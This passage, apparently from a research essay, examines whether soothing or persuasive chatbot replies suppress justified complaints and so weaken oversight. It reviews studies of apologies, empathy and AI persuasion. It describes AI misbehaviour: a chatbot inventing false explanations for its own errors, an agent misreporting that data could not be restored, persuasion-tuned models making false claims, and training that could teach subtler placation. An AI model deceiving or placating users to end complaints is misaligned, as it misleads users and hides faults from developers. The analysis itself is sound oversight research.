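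Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size. Additional training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which outperformed deep canvassing, a technique that begins with listening sympathetically to a person's views and experiences. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions.

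The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, for example, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, possibly because a model pressed to produce many facts runs out of true ones. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer errors. But nothing in the result suggests that readers could tell the true claims from the false ones.

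AI can persuade people with accurate claims. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true. The same ability would be useful for resolving mistaken objections.

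If a user's objection is justified, an explanation that talks her out of it must contain something false or leave out something important. The chatbot that invents a separate rule for coats in the sale can do so without intending to deceive her, just by producing a plausible account of why 60 days and 30 days could both be correct.

### Why an explanation may work better than sympathy

Sympathy leaves the customer's belief in the error intact, whereas a false explanation attacks it. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose phoning the shop costs her £15 worth of time and trouble. She thinks there is a probability p that the shop is at fault, and that if it is, a call has a 20% chance of getting her money back. She is also angry enough to put a value a on seeing the wrong acknowledged. She phones if

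p × 0.2 × price + a > £15

Say that p starts at 0.9 and a at £12. Sympathy halves her anger, reducing a to £6, but leaves p unchanged. A false explanation lowers p to 0.3, and her anger falls in proportion, to £4, because she is now less sure that anyone wronged her. The left-hand side of the formula then has these values:

| | £30 coat | £120 coat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | £17.40 | £33.60 |
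| After sympathy | £11.40 | £27.60 |
| After a false explanation | £5.80 | £11.20 |

Sympathy stops her from phoning about the £30 coat, because the call was only worthwhile while she was angry. She still phones about the £120 coat, since the chance of a refund is reason enough. The false explanation stops both calls, because it removes her financial reason to complain and most of her anger.

The numbers are invented, and an explanation she didn't believe would not have this effect and might even make her angrier. But if the model is right, people checking replies for placation should examine the factual content as well as the tone. A curt chatbot that confidently explains away its errors could suppress more complaints than an effusive one that admits them.

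### Would a chatbot's reply have the same effect?

This research differs in several ways from a conversation about an AI system's mistake. The people who reappraised political news did so on purpose, often because a researcher had asked them to. A chatbot user has not agreed to be calmed, and some people object more strongly when they sense an attempt to soothe them. On the other hand, the chatbot supplies the comforting thought, which an angry person might not find alone.

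The incentives also differ. A protester rarely expects a personal payment, whereas a dissatisfied customer may calmly pursue a refund. Political action is a better comparison for reports that mainly help other people. If a chatbot gives a user twice the dose printed on a medicine's packet, and she notices and takes the correct dose, she has no refund to claim. Only indignation or public spirit would lead her to report the error, which developers would very much want to hear about.

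Persuasion may also be harder when the user has evidence. Few people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could have checked the policy claims against their own experience, whereas the owner of the coat has the shop's refusal as evidence and the patient has the packet. A false explanation is more dangerous when only the system seems to know the answer, as when Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore his data.

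It is unproven that the change in a user's state of mind affects whether she complains. None of these experiments gave people a justified objection to an AI system's mistake, varied how soothing or persuasive its reply was, and counted how many took the matter to someone who could fix it. Some people withdraw complaints after a company apologises, but that evidence concerns human organisations.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how large the effect of calming might be if the political findings did carry over. Suppose a soothing reply lowers anger by half a standard deviation. In Ford and colleagues' samples, a one-unit difference in anger went with a difference of about 0.25 in intentions, and the correlation between intentions and later action was 0.64. Multiplying the three gives

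0.5 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.08

So the reply would lower the inclination to complain by 0.08 standard deviations. If that inclination follows a bell curve and 100 of 1,000 users with justified objections would otherwise have complained, about 87 still would. Developers would lose 13% of the complaints, even though the effect on a typical user would be too small to notice. The estimate treats each correlation as cause and effect, which probably makes it too high. It also covers only the loss of anger, so it leaves out users who were convinced by a false explanation that there was no mistake.

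## What company apologies do to complaints

Experiments with companies have come closer than the political studies to counting lost complaints. In most of them, the apology came from a person or a mass email, so applying the results to chatbots requires extrapolation. In a few newer ones, AI suggests replies to human staff or talks to customers itself.

### An apology that removed bad ratings

The closest evidence comes from eBay's German website, where buyers rate sellers as positive, neutral or negative. At the time, a buyer and a seller could agree to withdraw a rating so that it no longer counted towards the seller's score. Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009), in *The Power of Apology*, worked with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month on the site. Between November 2007 and April 2008, the firm emailed all 632 customers who had left a neutral or negative rating and asked them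 to withdraw it. Each customer received, at random, an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5. The average purchase cost €23.20.

After the apology, 44.8% of customers withdrew their ratings, compared with 19.3% of those offered the smaller payment and 22.9% of those offered the larger one. Payments worked less well on customers who had spent more, but the apology showed no such pattern. But only about 120 customers received the apology, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of price.

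The firm admitted no fault and offered no refund or change to its service. In Abeler and colleagues' example, it told a customer whose order had arrived late that the manufacturer had sent the wrong goods and that the firm had "no direct influence on the delivery time". Customers who withdrew their ratings after this email therefore received only words in return. The firm had read the complaints and still knew what had gone wrong, but later buyers could no longer see them.

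Those warnings mattered because about 99% of ratings on eBay were positive, so a bad one stood out. Sellers also lost an official certificate if their share of positive ratings fell below 98%. For example, a seller with 9,750 positive ratings and 250 negative ones would be at 97.5%, too low to keep the certificate. If 44.8% of the unhappy customers withdrew their ratings, 138 negative ones would remain out of 9,888. The seller would then be at 98.6% and keep the certificate without having improved anything.

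Abeler and colleagues concluded that a rating system may work less well if people can withdraw their ratings, and noted that eBay had since stopped allowing this. An AI company would run a similar risk if it let users delete a thumbs-down after the chatbot had apologised. It could avoid this by keeping the first rating alongside any later one.

No group in the experiment received a bare request to withdraw the rating, which is a large gap. If 40% of customers would have agreed to such a request, the apology added less than five percentage points and the offers of money put off about half of those willing to help. Customers may well have seen the money as a bribe. The apologetic email also differed from the others by mentioning the customer's own reason for complaining, blaming someone else and speaking of solving the problem together, so the excuse may have had as much effect as the sympathy.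 And since the firm asked for a withdrawal, the result doesn't show how many customers would have removed a rating after an apology alone.

### Apologies to late Uber riders

According to standard economic theory, the eBay apology should have failed because it cost the firm nothing, so an unreliable seller could have sent it as easily as a reliable one. Halperin, Ho and colleagues modeled this idea and tested it on 1.5 million Uber customers in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2019, published in *The Economic Journal* in 2022).

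In the model, a customer can't see whether a company is good or bad. A late ride might be the company's fault, or it might be due to traffic. She stays with the company if she thinks it is probably better than the alternatives. The company apologises if

π × (increase in the chance that she stays) > κ

where π is the profit from keeping her and κ is the cost of the apology.

Suppose an apology makes a customer 20 percentage points more likely to stay. A good company expects to earn $50 from her if she stays, while a bad one expects only $10 because she will soon find out how unreliable it is. The apology is therefore worth $10 to the good company and $2 to the bad one. If it comes with a $5 coupon, only the good company will send it, and the customer is right to be reassured. Both companies will send an apology that costs nothing, so she can learn nothing from it. A chatbot's apology costs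 almost nothing, so by this reasoning users should ignore it.

The experiment took place in 2017 in six of Uber's largest markets, all in the United States. It included riders whose trips ended much later than the app had predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, Uber sent some of them one of three apologies. In the basic one, Uber said it was sorry that the trip had fallen short. In another it added "that's our fault", and in the third it promised that it was working on more dependable arrival times. Four of the eight groups received a $5 coupon, one of them without an apology, and a control group received neither an apology nor a coupon.

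The table shows how each group's spending differed from the control group's, after subtracting the value of any coupons used:

| Email | First 7 days, no coupon | First 7 days, coupon | First 84 days, no coupon | First 84 days, coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | (control group) | +1.5% | (control group) | +0.8% |
| Basic apology | +0.7% | +1.5% | −0.9% | +0.9% |
| Apology accepting fault | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.6% | +1.1% |
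| Apology with a promise | −0.2% | +0.8% | −1.4% | −0.6% |

Each figure could be off by a percentage point or more, but coupons generally raised spending in the first week, while apologies alone made no clear difference. When Halperin and colleagues pooled the results for the three apologies, riders who had received one without a coupon were spending slightly less than the control group by day 84. The coupons seem to have worked partly as amends, since a $5 coupon sent after a late ride did better than a $5 promotion sent at random times, although the two offers had different terms.

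When riders had a second or third late trip, Uber again chose at random which of them would get another apology email. A second apology with a coupon had no detectable effect, and a third reduced spending compared with riders who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think that customers hear an apology as a promise to do better, and judge the company more harshly when it lets them down again. In their summary for VoxEU, a website on economic policy, they write that riders who received an explicit promise, even with a coupon, would have spent more by day 84 if Uber had sent no apology. That claim is stronger than their estimates support, because the 0.6% drop in spending among riders who received both a promise and a coupon could easily be chance.

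Only about 30% of riders opened such emails, so the effect on those who read them was probably larger than the average effect. The coupon was also a limited remedy, since it did not correct the app's estimates.

### Keeping a customer and ending a complaint

An apology can end a complaint without keeping the customer. The eBay experiment measured whether customers withdrew a rating, which took only a few clicks. The Uber experiment measured how much customers went on spending, which depends on money and on whether they expect the next ride to be late. In Hirschman's terms, the eBay apology reduced voice (complaining), and the Uber apologies failed to prevent exit (leaving). A customer could also withdraw her rating and then shop elsewhere, in which case the firm would lose her business and other buyers would no longer see her warning.

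The people who received the apologies also differed. Every eBay customer had already complained, and the firm was replying to them. Uber wrote to every rider who had arrived late enough, including riders who had hardly noticed the delay, and some may have first learned from the apology that the estimate was wrong.

Halperin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. First, changing a rating takes a customer very little effort, so even a weak apology might be enough to prompt it. Second, the eBay firm offered money in exchange for a favour, whereas Uber gave it as a present, which may be why money did so much better in the Uber experiment.

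The eBay result is more relevant to AI oversight than the Uber result, because a report about a chatbot's mistake is also easy to drop and often brings the user nothing. The Uber researchers did not measure complaints. Their finding on repeated apologies suggests that a chatbot which apologises three times for the same fault may lose the user's goodwill, but the user may leave rather than complain.

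### Sympathy and admissions of fault

The eBay firm said it was sorry without accepting blame, as companies that fear lawsuits often do. Robbennolt (2003), in *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, tested whether that omission matters. She asked 145 staff at a university to imagine that a cyclist had knocked them down and broken their arm. In the scenario, the cyclist offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs, and they said whether they would settle for that.

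Some participants read that the cyclist had not apologised. Others read a partial apology, which expressed only sympathy ("I am so sorry that you were hurt"), or a full apology, which also accepted blame ("The accident was all my fault"). The offer of money was the same in every version.

| Apology | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% |
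| Full | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

The full apology led the most people to accept the offer. Sympathy alone mainly made people unsure, so fewer accepted or rejected it. An unsure person in a legal dispute can think it over while the offer stands, but an unsure chatbot user may close the window and never return to the complaint, which has the same effect as dropping it.

These percentages come from only about 20 people per group, and the advantage of a full apology over none narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second experiment with 361 people, Robbennolt found no significant effect of apologies on acceptance, although full apologies still improved people's opinion of the cyclist. Sympathy alone helped little when the injury was serious or the cyclist was clearly to blame, but people considered it better than no apology when the injury was minor or the blame uncertain. Later, according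 to the University of Illinois, Robbennolt surveyed more than 550 people about a hypothetical injury and found that apologies generally lowered the sums they demanded, though the effect again depended on the kind of apology.

If this also applies to AI systems, a sympathetic reply would work best on users who have lost little or are not sure the system was wrong. The customer with the £120 coat would probably want an admission, which she could at least quote when she phoned the shop.

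Robbennolt's first experiment also bears on the theory that an apology must involve some sacrifice or risk to be convincing. She told some participants that the law would keep the cyclist's apology out of court, and others that a court could use it as evidence. The theory predicts that an apology that could lose the cyclist a lawsuit would be more convincing. Participants who were told that the apology could be used in court were less likely to think the cyclist had apologised to avoid being sued. But the rule had no detectable effect on how sincere they found the apology or on whether they would settle. Like the eBay customers, participants responded to an apology even when the person making it gave up or risked little.

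### How a service script works

Companies often write their apologies in advance. A typical script for an unhappy customer is to acknowledge the problem, show empathy, offer reassurance and close the conversation. Uber followed most of this pattern in its promise email. It acknowledged that the trip "took longer than expected", told the rider "you deserve better" and assured them that it was working hard on its arrival times. The eBay firm began its email similarly, with regret that the customer was dissatisfied, and closed with the link for withdrawing the rating.

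In a live chat, the script usually comes with a procedure. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer first deals with a chatbot. If that fails, a human agent takes over and can search a library by keyword for suggested replies and the standard procedure for each type of problem. The procedures set out what agents are allowed to do about a refund, an exchange or a late delivery, and the replies give them something to say even when the procedure allows no remedy.

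Ni and colleagues divide the chats into three stages, in which the agent identifies the problem and proposes a solution, works on it, and then confirms that the customer has no other concerns. Their made-up example ends with the customer writing "Nothing else. Thank you!" But on average, 38% of Taobao's customers contacted it again about the same issue within three days, so the end of a chat was a poor sign that the issue was settled.

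Scripts can still help an agent who has dealt with angry people all day stay civil, and a customer who hears her problem described correctly knows that the agent has understood it. But a script that goes straight from reassurance to goodbye has no step for recording the fault. The shop could add one, so that the agent would report that the chatbot was quoting the wrong deadline before saying goodbye to the coat customer.

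### When AI suggests the agent's words

Language models can now write much of the script as the conversation unfolds. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; later published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. Between late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of these agents an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past chats, especially those of the best agents, and taught it to favour empathetic replies. One of its suggestions was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap".

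Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Their customers' requests to escalate to a manager fell by almost 25%, from about 60 in every 1,000 chats to about 45.

Better solutions could explain the fall, since customers don't need a manager if the agent fixes the problem. Savchuk (2023), in *Generative AI Can Boost Productivity Without Replacing Workers*, quotes Brynjolfsson as saying that "people like it when you solve their problems". The agents' tone hardly changed, which also counts against soothing as the explanation. A language model scored the positivity of their messages at 0.89, on a scale from −1 to 1, before they got the assistant, and the score rose by only 0.02 afterwards.

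But the share of problems that agents solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase small enough to be chance. If all 60 requests for a manager came from the 180 chats in every 1,000 that ended without a solution, there was one request for every three such chats, and solving 13 more problems would have prevented about four requests. That leaves roughly 11 of the 15 to explain in some other way.

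Speed may account for some of them. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, down from 43, and a customer who quickly gets a sensible diagnosis has less reason to lose faith in the agent. The assistant also made the agents' English more fluent and idiomatic, so they may have seemed more competent whether or not their answers had improved. Customers' messages became more positive by half a standard deviation, but their answers to satisfaction surveys did not change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat requests for a manager as a measure of customers' confidence in the agent, which can rise for good or bad reasons.

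The study cannot show how much of the fall came from soothing. The company introduced the assistant gradually instead of assigning it at random, except in a pilot with about 50 agents. The researchers counted requests for a manager but had no data on how many customers reached one. They also did not look separately at customers whose problems stayed unsolved. If those customers stopped asking for managers too, the assistant was suppressing justified escalation.

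### Happier customers with the same problems

Ni and colleagues could compare customers' opinions with what happened next. In January and February 2024, Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 fairly new agents at Taobao, who handled 2.56 million chats in four weeks. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

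Customers gave higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, and the share of bad ratings (one or two out of five) fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. Agents ignored most of the suggestions. Using them in every chat would have cut the share by an estimated 5.4 points. Yet customers came back about the same problem within three days as often as before. The contrast was sharpest among the agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment. Their share of bad ratings fell by 21.5 points, with no detectable change in how many customers returned.

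The researchers think this happened because the assistant gave agents no new powers. Alibaba's procedures still determined who could get a refund, so agents could understand a problem sooner and discuss it better but could not do more to fix it. Agents seem to have improved more at soothing customers than at solving their problems, although customers may also have liked the faster service. A manager who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that agents were solving more problems.

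However, the same data are evidence against the idea that pleasant service silences people. If the assistant had persuaded many customers with unsolved problems to give up, we would expect fewer of them to have returned. The assistant could have hidden that drop by also causing agents to solve fewer problems, but there is no sign of this among most agents. Customers seem to have rated the conversation well and still come back for their refund. But they had money or goods at stake, and a user with nothing to gain from a second attempt might not have returned.

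The assistant did change what customers told the company. When agents used it, customers wrote shorter and simpler messages, gave more brief replies such as "yes", and sent fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues interpret this as saved effort, and they are probably right. But photographs of defects, such as a torn seam, are also evidence, so a company that receives fewer of them may know less about what is wrong with its goods.

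### Chatbots, anger and word of mouth

In both of these studies, a human agent decided what to send. *Effect of AI Chatbot's Interactivity on Consumers' Negative Word-of-Mouth Intention* (Yim, 2024) tested what happens when customers talk directly to a chatbot. In the experiment, 300 people discussed a faulty product with chatbots that differed in social interactivity, which was meant to make them seem warm, and message interactivity, which was meant to make them seem competent.

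Both kinds led people to see more empathy in the chatbot, and they were then less angry and less inclined to speak badly of the company to others. The research on political anger would predict this sequence, and here an AI system triggered it. Sounding competent also helped, not just sounding warm, so a company could not rule out placation just by removing the sympathetic phrases from its chatbot's replies.

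The product was at fault in this experiment, not the chatbot. Customers may be less forgiving when a chatbot sympathises over its own mistake. Yim also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and the Uber and Taobao results show how much customers' feelings about an apology or a chat can differ from what they do next. Someone who decides not to warn her friends may still demand a refund. Some customers become angrier when a chatbot claims to understand how they feel, and complain more as a result.

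## When soothing makes people object more

Soothing words can also make people object more. If the customer who lost £120 on her coat reads "I can hear how frustrated you are", she may feel that her mood is none of the chatbot's business and object more sharply. Psychologists call this resistance reactance. When people sense that someone is trying to steer or limit them, they want to reassert their freedom, often by doing the opposite of what that person seems to want.

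Even a kind remark about her feelings can come across as an attempt to steer her. She wrote about a refund, but the chatbot's reply is about her temper and implies that she should calm down. If she wasn't upset, the chatbot has also misjudged her.

Reactance is the best reason to think that placation threatens oversight less than it first appears, because a soothing reply can irritate people into pressing their case. Whether a reply soothes or irritates seems to depend on who is speaking, who caused the fault, whether a repair follows and how often the user has heard the same words.

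### Sympathy from a machine

"Bots with Empathy", by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang in *MIS Quarterly*, describes three experiments in which chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative feelings. One experiment used a live chatbot built on a language model. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), these messages often triggered reactance. Customers thought the chatbot less competent, rated the service lower and were less satisfied. According to the university's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026), the same empathy still helped when it came from a human employee.

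The university's summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size. The experiments measured people's opinions of the chatbot and the service, so they do not show that irritated customers complained more.

People may mind sympathy from a machine because they don't expect it to have feelings. In *Bots with Feelings*, a study of chatbots that expressed positive emotion, the same researchers argued that a cheerful message can lift a customer's mood but also conflict with the customer's idea of what a machine is. McGill University's *Bots with feelings* dates those experiments to 2019 and 2020, before most people had talked to a chatbot that wrote fluently. The newer experiment with a language model suggests that people still feel this discomfort, though it could fade as they get used to warm chatbots.

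One large experiment found no backlash. Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, asked 1,208 American employees to recall something at work that had made them angry and discuss it with an expert in managing emotions. The expert was always GPT-4o, but some participants believed it was a woman called Emily Carter. The model encouraged participants in all four groups to reappraise the event. In two of the groups, it also validated their anger and claimed to share it, with lines such as "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well".

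The table shows how much anger fell on a seven-point scale:

| Participants believed they were talking to | Neutral messages | Validating messages |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| A human | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Validation reduced anger by about a quarter of a point more than neutral replies did, whether people believed the speaker was an AI or a human. Believing it was an AI made the conversation about 0.3 points less calming, but a validating AI calmed people roughly as much as a neutral human. The researchers excluded 87 people who did not believe Emily Carter was human, which may have left more trusting people in the groups told she was human. Because everyone had a conversation, some of the fall in anger may have come just from telling the story.

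A labelled AI can therefore claim to share people's feelings and still calm them. But these participants knew they were there to discuss their emotions. The AI had not caused their anger, and they did not need it to fix anything.

### Sympathy for the chatbot's own mistake

The effect of a chatbot's sympathy may depend heavily on whose failure prompted it. Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, proposed that sympathy about a customer's bad experience with a product or service makes the chatbot seem warmer and improves people's opinion of the service, but sympathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent and lowers that opinion. Their laboratory experiments gave what they call "suggestive evidence" for both effects. The university's summaries of the later experiments include no case in which a chatbot's empathy helped, so the benefit may be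 less dependable than the harm.

If the distinction holds, it weakens the case that soothing threatens oversight, because soothing would work worst on complaints about the AI system's own errors. A chatbot that says "I understand how annoying my mistake must be" reminds the coat customer that it got the date wrong and gives her no reason to trust its next answer.

But users do not always know who is at fault. The shop's chatbot could write to the coat customer, "I'm sorry the shop turned you down," which presents the chatbot's own error as a bad experience with somebody else. She might accept the sympathy and get angry at the returns staff, who may know nothing about the chatbot's 60-day answer.

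Some reactance also comes from the failure itself, before the chatbot offers any sympathy. Han, Yin and Zhang (2021) reported two laboratory experiments on chatbot failures that interrupted a service in *Interruptions during a service encounter*. They attributed customers' lower opinion of the service to reactance, which showed up as anger and negative thoughts, and proposed giving customers a choice as a remedy. A choice that includes talking to a person who can approve the refund could calm the coat customer without ending her complaint.

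### Anger and humanlike chatbots

A chatbot can raise hopes of help without saying anything sympathetic. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) studied how customers react when a company gives its chatbot a name, a face and a human manner. In one experiment, people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken and that the replacement would come too late. To make some of them angry, the researchers added delays and unhelpful phone calls to the story. Everyone then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", who had a face and wrote as "I".

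People who had read the more infuriating version gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the automated centre 2.58. Among those who had read the less infuriating version, the difference was not significant. When the researchers repeated the experiment with sadness instead of anger, Jamie got 2.53 stars and the automated centre 1.90. The same manner may therefore comfort sad users and irritate angry ones.

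Crolic and colleagues attribute this to disappointment rather than reactance. In another experiment, people were asked before the chat how likely the chatbot was to take action and say calming things. They expected more from Jamie, rating its likely helpfulness at 5.50 out of seven, compared with 4.94 for the automated centre. Afterwards they rated the two about equally. Both chatbots had disappointed people, but Jamie fell further short of their expectations, and the researchers argue that angry customers are quicker to punish a company for letting them down.

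Solving the problem seemed to remove the penalty. In an experiment, 365 people read an infuriating story and then got either clear answers from a chatbot or an ambiguous outcome. Those who got clear answers thought equally well of the company whichever chatbot they had used. Among those left with an ambiguous outcome, the company's average rating was 4.28 out of seven after talking to Jamie and 5.06 after using the automated centre. The difference in the chatbots' effect between the two outcomes narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that solving the problem removes the penalty is not firm.

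Lowering expectations also helped. When the chatbot warned people that it was "just a bot" and might not be able to help, they no longer expected more of Jamie, and the penalty for being humanlike disappeared.

### "Stop. Take a breath."

In early 2026, ChatGPT users objected to the soothing language of GPT-5.2 Instant, then the service's most-used model, which often reassured people who had not asked for reassurance. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026) describes replies that began "First of all — you're not broken" and repeatedly told users to take a breath or stop spiralling. People complained on Reddit that they felt "infantilized" because the model assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

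OpenAI released a replacement on 3 March. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company conceded that the old model's tone could feel "cringe" and that the model made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said the new model would use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

Repetition probably added to users' annoyance. Hall, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'*, notes that the formulaic replies had become a source of memes. A phrase that comforts someone once can sound like a script by the tenth time, much as a third apology email from Uber did more harm than good. But users also objected to being misread, and we can't tell from this episode how much of their annoyance came from that and how much from the repetition.

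Oversight worked here. Users noticed a fault, complained where OpenAI could see it, and got it changed, as they had when the company withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. They also gave OpenAI information that its tests could miss, since the company observed that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". Heavy use of soothing language produced many complaints in this case, which is evidence against the view that such language quietly stops people from complaining.

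### How developers make soothing smoother

People complained partly because they could see the soothing. In its announcement, OpenAI compares how its old and new models answer someone who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model's reply opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI says the new one "jumps straight into the answer" without such a statement.

The new reply begins with the observation that many people struggle with dating there, "including smart, attractive, socially capable people", and usually not because something is wrong with them. Further down, it tells the user that they might not be the problem. The reply still reassures the user, but it now does so through an observation about other people, which gives the user less to object to.

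This is a single example that the company chose, and the user was not reporting a fault, but it shows that a developer can remove an irritating phrase while keeping its purpose. Research on chatbots that help people change their habits treats reactance as something a designer can reduce through wording. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) found that polite feedback provoked less reactance, although the title suggests that such feedback may also be boring.

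Training could produce the same result without anyone intending it. If users give a thumbs-down to "Take a breath" but not to a subtler reassurance, a model trained on those ratings will learn the subtler one. Because users would penalize only the soothing they notice, reactance would leave the model using the kind that works.

### Objecting to the tone instead of the error

When users complain that a chatbot is condescending, the developer does not learn which of its answers are wrong. Tone is also much easier to complain about than a wrong answer. Anyone can recognise "Stop. Take a breath." as patronising, and people who have received the same phrase can compare notes on Reddit, but few customers would notice that a chatbot had given them the wrong returns deadline.

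So a soothing reply could increase the total number of complaints while reducing the number of useful ones. Suppose a shop's chatbot has given 1,000 customers the wrong date, and 100 of them would report the error after a plain reply. A soothing reply calms some customers and annoys others, so 120 complain, but 50 of them write only about being patronised. The shop receives 20% more complaints, but only 70 report the wrong date, 30% fewer than after a plain reply.

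OpenAI tracks the two kinds of problem separately. It tests new models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and it reported that GPT‑5.3 Instant hallucinated (made things up) 22.5% less often on this test when it could search the web and 9.6% less often when it could not. So some factual objections reach the developer and help improve the model. But the test includes only errors that users noticed and flagged, so it misses conversations in which a smooth reply persuaded someone to let an error go.

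### Irritated users may just leave

Reactance helps oversight only if irritated people tell someone, and many reactions in these studies were silent. ChatGPT users who cancelled over its tone chose what Hirschman called exit, although some also explained why in public. In Crolic and colleagues' experiments, angry people who had dealt with Jamie were less willing to buy the camera (2.73 out of seven) than those who had dealt with the automated centre (3.57).

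Crolic and colleagues also had records of 461,689 chats with a telecommunications company's chatbot in 2016 and 2017. Customers could rate each chat at the end, but only 7.5% of chats received a rating, and the average was 2.16 stars. By a rough calculation from the researchers' model, a customer whose messages were one standard deviation angrier than average was very slightly less likely to leave a rating, with about a 7.3% chance instead of 7.5%. A different version of the analysis weakly linked anger with more ratings, so the safest reading is that anger made almost no difference. Ratings were much more common when the chatbot specifically asked for feedback.

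People who feel that a chatbot has misjudged them may also tell it less. Temple University (2025) summarises a study, published in *MIS Quarterly*, of chatbots that screen people for mental health problems. Participants saw the chatbots as more judgmental, meaning that they rushed to a conclusion without properly understanding the issue, partly because the chatbots were worse at making them feel heard. This made people less willing to use the service, disclose information or follow its recommendations. Mental health screening is more sensitive than a conversation about a coat, but a customer who has decided that the chatbot will never understand might likewise close the window before explaining where the 60-day deadline came from.

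## How complaints reach the people who can fix the system

A user still dissatisfied after a chatbot's reply can rate the reply, ask to speak to staff, write to a regulator, report the case to an incident database or go to the press. These routes reach people with different powers, from a returns manager who can refund a customer £120 for a coat to a developer who can retrain the model.

### Objections inside the chat

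Most objections start in the conversation, and many end there. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Researchers at Stanford University wrote the questions. Anthropic then ran its analysis tool, Clio, which uses a language model to label conversations and releases only grouped results.

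Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, arose in 49.7% of conversations. Examples include vague requests, misunderstandings and wrong answers. The model alone caused 38.6% of these cases and the user alone caused 19.4%. Both contributed to the other 42%, typically when an unclear request led the model to guess wrongly.

Users made an active attempt to put things right in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, or about 98,000 in all. They corrected the model, supplied missing material or rephrased the request. The rest changed the subject, gave up or left the model to sort it out. Some responses worked better than others:

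| What the user did | Conversations with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler answer | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Reworded the request (one common type) | Lower; 19.8% were unproductive |

So objecting often helps the person who does it. But users who challenge a model's reasoning may know more about the subject than those who just reword their request, and that knowledge would help them succeed even if they didn't object. The "productive" label also came from a model. It meant that the friction led to clarification, better understanding or better output, and the model could have mislabelled a user who accepted a plausible but false explanation as one who had understood.

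In the study, users pushed back less where mistakes would do the most harm. They substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, but in 52% of those with the highest stakes, such as legal filings. The share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that this weakens oversight where it matters most, although asking for an explanation can also be a way to check the output.

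Users may not react to a problem at all. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were clearly visible from the user's behaviour, and 9% were mixed. These figures cover only the problems that the model could find in a transcript.

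Many of these users had sent one message and left. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. A large gap remains between this study and the 78.7% in the Stanford one, probably because friction is easiest to detect when the user reacts to it, whereas Potts and Sudhof were looking for failures that drew no reaction.

Four newer models also answered 2,000 of the old messages. They failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The people who wrote the messages never saw the new answers, so the test cannot show whether today's users would have objected.

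Silence is hard to interpret because satisfied users are quiet too. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up 1.25% of users' messages, since people often leave once they have what they need.

### Buttons, staff, databases and the press

Rating buttons send feedback to the developer, but few people press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined about 6,300 conversations between 372 Google programmers and an internal coding assistant. The programmers rated 0.6% of exchanges, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which used ratings of Claude's replies, warns that people may be most likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly.

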